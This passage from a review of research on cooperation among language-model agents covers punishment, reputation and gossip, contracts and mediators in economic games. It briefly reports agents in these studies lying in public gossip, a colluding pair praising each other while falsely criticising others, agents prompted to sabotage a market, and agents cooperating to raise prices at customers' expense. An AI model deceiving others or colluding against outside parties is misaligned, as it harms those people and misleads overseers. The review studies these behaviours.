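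Punishment can leave the group worse off even when it raises contributions. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) tested 360 versions of a public goods game with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

Agents can also lose more from punishment than they gain from cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, play a public goods game with punishment. Letting the agents send one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the endowment but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128. Higher contributions increase the group's total payoff before punishment, so the drop must have come from more punishment.

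### Can rewards work without punishment?

None of these experiments gave agents rewards without punishments, so the agents' preference for rewards in *Corrupted by Reasoning* doesn't show which of the two makes others contribute. A direct test would run the same game with neither, with rewards only, with punishments only and with both, and compare payoffs as well as contributions.

Other experiments test willingness to punish on its own. In one task from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, an agent is told that it gave its partner 50 points and got nothing back. It can then pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner. There are no later rounds, so punishing can't change how the partner treats it in the game. *Outraged AI* (2025) had models judge how one player split points with another, then decide whether to pay to punish the player who made the split. It concludes that models give more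 weight to emotion than to cost when they enforce fairness.

Agents seem more reluctant to punish when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and chose their own rules for a public goods game. An outside program, searching for rules that worked well, arrived at ones that called for agents to spend their own tokens punishing low contributors. The agents preferred rules that did not require anyone to spend tokens on enforcement, such as a minimum contribution of 1% of each player's wealth with "automatic" adjustments, although nothing in the simulation carried out those adjustments.

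## Does reputation raise cooperation between strangers?

When an agent buys from a seller it will never meet again, direct reciprocity can't protect it, but indirect reciprocity can if the seller expects later customers to find out how it behaved. Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game.

### When does it pay to help a stranger?

In the donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If c is 1 and b is 5, each donation raises the two players' total by 4 but leaves the donor 1 worse off. The recipient can't repay the donor, because the two meet only once and each player's next partner is someone new.

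Suppose donors refuse to help anyone they know has refused others. A player who refuses now saves the cost of helping, c. When that player later needs help, the donor knows about the refusal with probability q and withholds the benefit, b, so the player loses qb on average. A selfish player therefore does better by helping if qb > c, or q > c/b, a condition that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998. With b = 5 and c = 1, q must exceed 0.2. If only one donor in ten knew about the refusal, a selfish player would refuse, because they would save 1 and lose only 0.5 on average.

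Nowak and Sigmund's model used *image scoring*, in which a player's reputation improves with every donation and worsens with every refusal. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that this rule doesn't distinguish between refusing to donate to punish a free rider and refusing to donate to exploit a generous player. Both refusals lower the player's reputation, so punishing free riders puts the punisher at a disadvantage.

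Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* how helping indiscriminately undermines cooperation. When everyone is helping, players who help indiscriminately earn as much as players who check reputations first, so they can become common. Free riders then do well because few players refuse them.

Norms that take the recipient's reputation into account can avoid this. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under four norms. The last column gives the approximate cooperation rate in simulations from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). In these simulations, b was five times c and all players agreed about everyone's reputation.

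| Norm | Helps a good player | Refuses a good player | Helps a bad player | Refuses a bad player | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | 75% |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | 96% |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 24% |

Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor can refuse to help a bad player without getting a bad reputation. Shunning gives a bad reputation to any donor who meets a bad player, whether or not they help, so bad reputations spread.

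A norm can also depend on the donor's own reputation. It then needs a judgment for each of eight situations (two possible actions, two reputations for the donor and two for the recipient), and a player's strategy needs an action for each of the four pairs of reputations. With two options for each of these 12 entries, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of norm and strategy. According to *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), only eight of them both sustain high cooperation in the donation game and resist invasion by other strategies. Theorists call them the *leading eight*. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) lists simple standing and stern judging among them and describes image scoring as unstable.

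### Do generations of agents learn to cooperate?

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes tested whether agents could develop such norms themselves. Each generation had 12 copies of one model, and each agent started with 10 units. Donors could give up any number of units, and the recipient got twice as many. Agents were prompted to finish with as many units as possible and told that the best half would survive.

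Before deciding how much to give, a donor saw what share of its units the recipient had given away the last time it was a donor. The donor also saw what the agent who received that gift had given someone else earlier, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed and six new ones joined. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times per model.

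Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents became richer on average over the generations, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's improved little and GPT-4o's became less generous. In the published examples, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, and GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%.

Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. The first generation gave an average of 50 to 54% in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish that.

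When donors saw only the recipient's last action instead of a longer record, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. This fits the theory, because a donor who sees only that someone refused can't tell whether the refusal was justified. But this compares a shorter record with a longer one, so it doesn't show how agents would behave without any record.

It is also unclear how much the survival of the richest agents affected the results. Claude may simply write more generous strategies whenever it revises old ones, and GPT-4o less generous ones. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this in a different experiment, where agents solved arithmetic problems and new agents received rewritten copies of older agents' prompts. Even when a random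 draw decided which agents to replace, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs the change wasn't statistically significant, but it is large enough to show why such experiments need a control.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude's agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average than they did when it wasn't available. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

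The study measured the average number of units agents ended with, but not how evenly the units were spread. If every donor always gave everything, the average would reach its maximum of 30,720, but the half of the agents who received last would finish with 61,440 each and the other half with nothing. The researchers therefore played each generation's game twice, so that every agent was a recipient in one of the final rounds, which made the selection of survivors fairer.

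### How does gossip work?

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record. In Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, agents have to rely on what others tell them. Their system, ALIGN, gives each agent the goal of maximising its own long-term payoff and describes it as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the main experiment, nine copies of a model play 36 donation games with c = 1 and b = 5. No pair meets twice, and each agent is the donor four times. Each game goes as follows:

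1. The donor reads its own history and a public log of all earlier messages, including any about the recipient.
2. It decides whether to help and gives a short reason. Only the recipient sees the decision.
3. The recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message about the donor of up to 150 words.
4. The message goes into the log, where every agent can read it. Nobody checks whether it is true.
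5. Both agents write down what they have learned and keep these notes for later games.

A donor therefore has to consider how its recipient treated others and what the recipient will write about the donor. The prompt mentions reputation, though not in the stated goal. The donor reads that the message will be permanent and visible to all, and the recipient reads that it can use the log to judge whether the donor is trustworthy. Some of gossip's effect may come from these hints.

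Zhu and colleagues also show when cooperation can be an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose agents help everyone except those with a reported defection, and recipients report honestly. An agent alternates between the two roles, and each round counts γ (gamma) times as much as the one before. A donor can then expect:

- by helping: −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) ÷ (1 − γ²)
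- by refusing: 0, because nobody helps it again

Helping is at least as good as refusing if γ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. Nowak and Sigmund's condition has the same ratio, but there it is a threshold for how likely others are to know about a refusal, while here it is a threshold for how much agents value the future. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the main experiment, helping is worth about 198. With γ = 0.1 it is worth about −0.5, so a selfish agent should refuse.

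As in repeated play, refusing everyone is also an equilibrium. The published proof has a gap, because if an agent refuses to help a known defector and the defector reports this honestly, later donors will refuse that agent too. The agent would do better to help the defector and keep its own good reputation. Image scoring has the same flaw, and a norm that excuses such refusals would avoid it. Agents that follow such a norm in ALIGN have to look up who made a complaint before believing that the refusal was unfair.

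The table shows how often donors helped. The first two columns are for a game with no stated end and γ = 0.99. In theory, selfish agents should cooperate only in the second column.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known final round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
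| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Gossip raised cooperation for all eight models, although results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely across the five runs. The effect depends on the game. When both players could help each other at the same time, as in a prisoner's dilemma, Llama's agents cooperated only 17% of the time with gossip and Gemini's only 23%. In Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, where different models play together, a reputation system raised the total payoff from 7% to only 23% of the way to the optimum.

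Agents sometimes lied or misread what had happened. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help, and a Qwen agent accused a donor of defecting when the donor had helped. Agents often kept cooperating despite such errors, possibly because they could compare the log with their own experience. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two.

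### Why do chat models cooperate too much?

Zhu and colleagues call the first four models in the table chat models and the other four reasoning models. They conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it serves their interests, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't. This qualifies the finding by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning models contributed less to a public good. A model that defects when cooperation doesn't serve its interests may still cooperate when it does.

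The comparison between models with and without reasoning is less clear than it looks, because the Kimi and Qwen models tested were "Instruct" versions, which usually answer without a long chain of thought. The best test is DeepSeek-V3.1, which was run both with and without reasoning. Both versions cooperated almost always when gossip made it worthwhile and never when they knew which round was last. But when future rounds barely counted, the version without reasoning still cooperated 27% of the time, while the version with reasoning never did. In one example, the reasoning version explained that defecting would save 1 unit, more than it would lose from a worse reputation.

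The chat models may cooperate too much because they don't work out whether a good reputation will benefit them. GPT-4o mini seems to respond to gossip without this calculation. It helped far more often when agents could gossip, but its behavior barely changed with whether the game had a known end or how much the future counted. A learned habit of being agreeable when others are watching would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't test for one. Failing to work out the value of a reputation can also lead to too little cooperation. One Gemini agent refused to help because it saw no way for others to reward or punish it later, even though its recipient was about to write a public message.

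### Does gossip benefit everyone?

Unlike Vallinder and Hughes, Zhu and colleagues measured the spread of payoffs as well as their size. For GPT-4o mini, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.63 without gossip to 0.02 with it (zero is perfect equality), and the agents also earned more. Most of the other models already had a Gini coefficient of zero without gossip, but only because no agent helped and they all earned nothing.

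In a repeated trust game with changing partners, gossip raised the share invested by DeepSeek's reasoning version from 0% to 70%. The agents gained a lot, but not equally, as gossip also raised the Gini coefficient from zero to 0.33.

Another experiment simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers chose between high quality and cheaper, low quality, while buyers chose between an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one and no purchase. With gossip, buyers published reviews of the sellers. These are the average profits per round for four of the eight models:

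| Model | Sellers, no gossip | Sellers, gossip | Buyers, no gossip | Buyers, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 1.06 | 1.91 | 1.06 | 2.93 |
| o4-mini | 0.72 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 2.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.86 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 1.17 | 2.33 |

Buyers earned more with gossip (written reviews) for all eight models, but sellers earned less for four. With reviews, Kimi's sellers offered high quality 99% of the time, but buyers chose the expensive product only 38% of the time, so the sellers paid for quality without getting much in return. Reviews can raise the total payoff and still leave sellers who improve their quality worse off.

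### Does reputation need altruists?

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), tested a system called RepuNet with 20 GPT-4o mini agents. Some had instructions to care about the group and others to care about their own gain. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and scored the partner from −1 to 1. It also assessed and scored itself, based on how it thought others saw it. It then decided whether it wanted to meet the partner again, and it could gossip about the partner to others.

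The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and invested with partners who could break a promise about sharing the proceeds. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
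| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Zhu and colleagues object that Ren and colleagues seeded the group with altruistic agents. Those agents can't explain the gap between the first and last rows, because the groups without reputation had them too and cooperation still collapsed. But the result may not extend to groups of purely selfish agents, because reputation may have worked by helping altruistic agents find and keep one another as partners.

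A more serious problem is that RepuNet does more than inform strangers about each other. Agents could meet the same partner again, remember how it had behaved and drop it, which is direct reciprocity combined with a choice of partners. Gossip, the only part that carries information to agents who weren't present, added just 2 to 4 percentage points. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so it gave little warning about free riders. Agents also write down how others see them, and being prompted to think about this may itself make them behave better.

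Ren and colleagues report cooperation rates but not how payoffs were distributed among agents. Agents with good reputations formed close clusters and isolated those with bad ones, so the gains from cooperation may have gone mostly to agents inside the clusters.

### What do models count as bad behaviour?

A reputation system depends on how its members judge each other. Chen's agents, for example, often gave a candidate's own record more weight than its group. Pires and colleagues tested such judgements directly by giving 21 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short stories in which a donor helped or refused to help a recipient. The prompt included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. The 43,200 stories varied the people's names, their apparent gender and culture, and the kind of help the recipient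 needed.

Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad people but differed on whether refusing them was acceptable, which puts these models between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule about bad people.

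Pires and colleagues then simulated players who judged one another by each model's norm. Llama 3.3's norm produced the most cooperation when all players shared the same opinions, but almost none when each player formed private opinions. Under stern judging, if A refuses to help B, an observer who thinks B is bad approves of A, while one who thinks B is good condemns A, so the two now disagree about A as well. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but private opinions reduced it much less because observers need to agree only on what A did.

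Asking a model to promote cooperation doesn't necessarily improve its norm. When the researchers told four models that their judgements could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. If players share their opinions of each other, this shift would reduce cooperation for a model that started near simple standing. The simulations measured only how much players cooperated, not how they shared the gains, and the players were simple programs rather than language model agents.

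*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) extended this work to three-player public goods games. Contributors in these games can't exclude a free rider from the benefits, so a single player with a bad reputation changes what a good player should do. Wei and colleagues found 128 norms that keep cooperation high and stable even when contributions are barely profitable for the group. All of them require players to contribute when both other players are good, and allow a good player to contribute nothing when exactly one of the others is bad.

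Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game, using neutral labels for the two actions and asking 50 times about each situation. Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models judged much as image scoring does, approving of contributions and disapproving of refusals almost regardless of who would benefit. When the prompt described the principles behind the leading eight or explained that refusing to contribute can be acceptable, the models approved of refusals more often if both other players had bad reputations, but usually still disapproved if only one did. Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving", because free riders could exploit a group that relied on such judgements. The experiment tested the models as judges, so it didn't measure the total or spread of payoffs that agents would get under these norms.

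Forgiveness also has a benefit that this criticism leaves out. Under 12 of the 128 successful norms, a group can get stuck if too many players start with bad reputations, because those players have too few chances to redeem themselves. In Wei and colleagues' own model, occasionally giving someone an undeserved good reputation can help such a group recover.

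## Which institutions work best, and who gets the gains?

The experiments on repetition, sanctions and reputation used different models, games and instructions, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Tewolde and colleagues built the CoopEval benchmark, which keeps the models and games the same and changes only the institution. They also added two institutions that agents help to design. A *mediator* plays for any agent that delegates its move, and a *contract* makes payments between agents depend on their actions.

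The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which appeared twice, with and without reasoning. Every prompt told the agent to maximise its own total points. The models played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs given earlier, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.
- In the public goods game, three players each contribute or keep 1 point, and contributions grow by half before the players share them.
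- In the trust game, both players choose at the same time. They earn 10 each if the sender invests and the receiver shares, and 4 each if neither does. If the sender invests and the receiver keeps everything, the sender gets 0 and the receiver 20.
- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise both earn the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Two players who name 5 earn 5 each, but one who switches to 4 earns 6. The same temptation recurs at 4 and 3, so self-interested players end up at 2.

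### How do contracts and mediators make cooperation pay?

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. A lone defector then earns 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel. These are the new payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
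| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice, and a payment of exactly 1 would leave the players indifferent.

A mediator acts for players who delegate to it, without changing the payoffs. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. Two delegators earn 2 each. A player who defects against a delegator earns only 1, because the mediator defects too. Delegating is therefore never worse than choosing either action directly. If the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, the other player could exploit that delegator by defecting.

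In CoopEval, the agents choose the contract or mediator themselves:

1. Each agent proposes one. A contract proposal sets a payment for each action, and a mediator proposal sets the mediator's move for each possible number of delegators.
2. Each agent approves or rejects every proposal. The one with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. If the winner is a contract, each agent decides whether to sign it, and it takes effect only if everyone signs.
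4. The agents play the game once. If there is a mediator, each agent can delegate or act for itself.

One good proposal is often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as profitable as keeping the money, no matter what the other players did. The trust game was harder, and most models proposed such contracts only 50 to 67% of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four institutions has an equilibrium that produces that outcome. Self-interested players can therefore sustain cooperation in all four dilemmas, although repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round. For reputation, the full result also assumes complete records, including those of earlier partners. The agents saw only the last three rounds, and the researchers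 prove a weaker result for that case.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by signing or cooperating alone if the other player rejects every contract and always defects. In theory, the institutions are equally capable of supporting cooperation, and any difference between them depends on how well agents use them.

### Which institution raises the total payoff most?

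On CoopEval's scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games below are the published payoffs, rescaled in the same way. "After selection" means the average after better-scoring models have displaced the others.

| Institution | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
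|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

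Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. Across the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediators 0.77. In the trust game, plain repetition beats both.

Mediators may do worse with three players because one agent that doesn't delegate can spoil the arrangement for the other two. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still picked its move partly at random, to "stay unpredictable". By contrast, once everyone has signed a good contract, each agent does best by cooperating even if another makes a mistake.

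The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to models that earn more. All six models start equally common. Over 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current population become more common. The models don't learn, so only their shares of the population change.

Without an institution, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that cooperate successfully earn the most. As they spread, they meet more partners like themselves, which raises their scores further. A model that does well by exploiting weak partners loses its advantage when those partners disappear. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest score and finished with the second-lowest.

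The simulation selected from only these six models, and none of them was built to exploit an institution. A score near 1 therefore shows that cooperation survives competition among ordinary models, a weaker test than a deliberate attack.

### Why does reputation do worse here than in other studies?

Reputation scored only 0.23 to 0.32 in CoopEval, but gossip raised cooperation to 60–100% in Zhu and colleagues' donation game. Both studies told agents to pursue their own payoff, so self-interest alone can't explain the difference.

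The information was harder to use in CoopEval, where agents read lists of neutral codes and points, such as a line stating that Agent 10 played A0 and received 2 points. Zhu and colleagues' agents read messages that praised or criticised someone, and Ren and colleagues' agents were given written assessments with a score. In CoopEval, adding the records of a partner's earlier partners lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23. A longer record did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, but that record was a short chain of donations, and the agents had written a strategy in advance.

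CoopEval also didn't give agents a shared norm for judging a record. Zhu and colleagues tested how much a shared norm matters by replacing the messages in their experiment with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the two numbers. Even when 1 meant good and 0 meant bad, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

In CoopEval, agents did not seem to reward partners much for cooperating. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. But partners have no history only in the first round, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time.

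The instructions differed in smaller ways. CoopEval told agents only that future partners would see their actions and might be influenced by them, while Zhu and colleagues mentioned reputation and Ren and colleagues told some agents to care about the group. Future rounds also counted for less in CoopEval than in Zhu and colleagues' game, since there was only an 80% chance of another round. That probably doesn't explain the different results, because average payoffs under reputation rose slightly when Tewolde and colleagues lowered the chance of another round from 90% to 70% in the prisoner's dilemma.

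Finally, CoopEval mixed different models, while the other three studies built each group from copies of one model. In a mixed group, a few defectors can spoil many encounters. Ren and colleagues also let agents drop bad partners, but CoopEval assigned new partners at random.

In the later essay *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, lead researcher Tewolde similarly suggests that agents find contracts and mediators easier to understand because both reduce the problem to a clear choice. He also warns that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the institutions and could change with others, such as a reputation system with an agreed norm.

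Agents can also respond to meaningless information. Tewolde describes a follow-up study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which agents received a score for how similar their partner supposedly was to them. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score was meaningful or random.

### Does the ranking hold in a marketplace?

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested eight arrangements in a more complicated setting. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to maximise their own utility and told them they had no obligation to cooperate.

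The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the researchers began adding programs that always cheated, and there were 16 of them by the end. The table shows the average total payoff per ordinary agent.

| Arrangement | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and add trading partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
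| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Mediators did well again, but contracts did worse than no institution. One reason is that the market already worked without institutions. Agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and could see how each had behaved, so even the "messages only" market had direct reciprocity. By contrast, CoopEval's baseline was a single round between agents with no history.

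The contracts also worked differently. In CoopEval, agents signed once and the program made the payments. In the marketplace, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages only. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The penalty for a breach was fixed at 6, the value of two units, which may have been too small to protect larger trades.

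Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences mean little. In a later test, they replaced the cheating programs with DeepSeek agents given a basic instruction to sabotage the market, and the ordinary agents' payoff rose by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs acted as extra trading partners, but chance could also have contributed. The gap between the mediator and the runner-up was similar, at 15%.

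The strongest attack tested combined tempting offers with messages that mixed real trades and invented motives, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. It lowered payoffs by 13% but didn't stop the market from working.

### Who gets the gains?

In the marketplace, the mediator produced the highest average payoff, but gains were more equal with the regulator. The average payoff was 17% lower with the regulator than with the mediator, and the Gini coefficient was 0.07 rather than 0.22. Multiplying each average by 1 minus its Gini coefficient, much as the welfare leaderboard combined fairness and efficiency, gives nearly equal scores of 1,212 for the mediator and 1,200 for the regulator.

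CoopEval's contracts also produced large gaps. These are each model's scores under contracts, rescaled as before:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
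| Qwen3-30B | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Judging from the table, contracts restored most of the lost efficiency without giving the models equal shares. Tewolde and colleagues don't measure equality or draw this conclusion.

A score above 1 means that an agent earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, so someone else must have earned less. Contracts don't cause unequal earnings when everyone cooperates, because all the players make and receive the same payments. Gaps appear when agents act differently, and they grow with the size of the payments. If the contract in the prisoner's dilemma charged 10 instead of 2, cooperating would still be the best choice, but a lone defector would end with −7 and its partner with 10.

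Claude's low average comes from the public goods game, where it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. Its average in the other three games was 0.85. A single bad run may explain the public goods result, which was an average payoff of 0.85 points with a margin of error of 0.62. If that margin is a standard error over the three runs, two runs at about 1.47 and one at −0.40 would produce those figures. GPT-4o did poorly in all four games.

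Tewolde and colleagues write that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" to agents that occasionally defected. But a well-designed contract pays cooperators when others defect, so being overly nice should hurt Claude only if the contract was badly designed or never took effect.

With mediators, the range was nearly as wide, from 0.24 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning. GPT-4o's average may be low partly because it defects instead of delegating. The mediator then defects too, and both players earn 1, so neither gains at the other's expense. But GPT-4o misses out on cooperation with everyone, while its partners miss out only when they meet GPT-4o. Repetition produced a lower total than mediators or contracts but the narrowest range, from 0.50 to 0.65.

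Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the agents' written reasoning for 15 possible motives, and a wish to reduce inequality was among those that almost never appeared. This is unsurprising, since the agents were told to maximise their own points. The check also covered only the final move in games with contracts or mediators, so it would have missed any concern for fairness while agents were proposing contracts or voting on them.

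### Do contracts help the stronger or the weaker side?

In CoopEval, gaps between models mostly reflect how well each one plays. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) instead gave two copies of the same model unequal positions. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. Each player's goal was to maximise its own score.

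The players, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour and 2 green ones. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who fails to reach it earns nothing. On the unequal boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

Suppose both routes take six moves. Red can finish alone with ten chips left and earn 70, while Blue earns 0. If Red uses a chip on one of Blue's squares, Red earns 65 and Blue 75. If Blue does the same for Red in return, they earn 70 each. Compared with Red finishing alone, this even swap raises Blue's score by 70 points and leaves Red's unchanged.

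Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's squares, but they broke 32% of these promises on average. Wyse and colleagues then let them negotiate a contract that listed specific squares, and a program enforced the contract. Across all boards, this raised the joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the unequal boards, Blue's score rose by 68% and Red's didn't change significantly. In 49% of these contracts, each side paid for the same number of squares, which fits the example above. The contracts made the outcome fairer, but a user represented by Red would not have gained significantly.

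Another type of contract let players promise each other points for reaching the goal. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was due to receive any. A one-way payment can be fair, since Red gives up 5 points for each chip it spends on Blue and could reasonably ask for compensation. But these contracts also let Red use its stronger position. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it finished 7.4 points ahead on average.

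The form of a contract also affected whether there were any gains to divide. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract that listed squares and was enforced by a program. With an informal contract, which was just the negotiation itself as interpreted by another model at each move, both reached the goal 46% of the time. Both kinds of contract covered only about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed help with, so the players still had to trade. Players with the informal contract proposed fewer trades, often because they thought it already covered what they needed.

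All these scores measure only how the players fare. Tewolde warns that agents may cooperate at the expense of people outside the game. In Yao and colleagues' Cournot game, for example, two agents raised their profits by producing less. A benchmark that scored only the agents would record this as successful cooperation, even though customers would pay higher prices.

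## Do choices in these games predict behaviour elsewhere?

An agent's choices in a game matter mostly because they might help predict what it will do elsewhere, such as when it buys supplies or shares a resource with other agents. Standard preference tests have earned some trust when used on people because they give stable scores and predict choices with real money at stake. Researchers have only begun to check whether the tests do the same for agents.

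### Separating what an agent values from how it errs

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, describe an agent with two sets of numbers. One set covers what the agent values, and the other covers how its decisions depart from those values. The agent scores an outcome like this:

m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × gap between payoffs + v × environment

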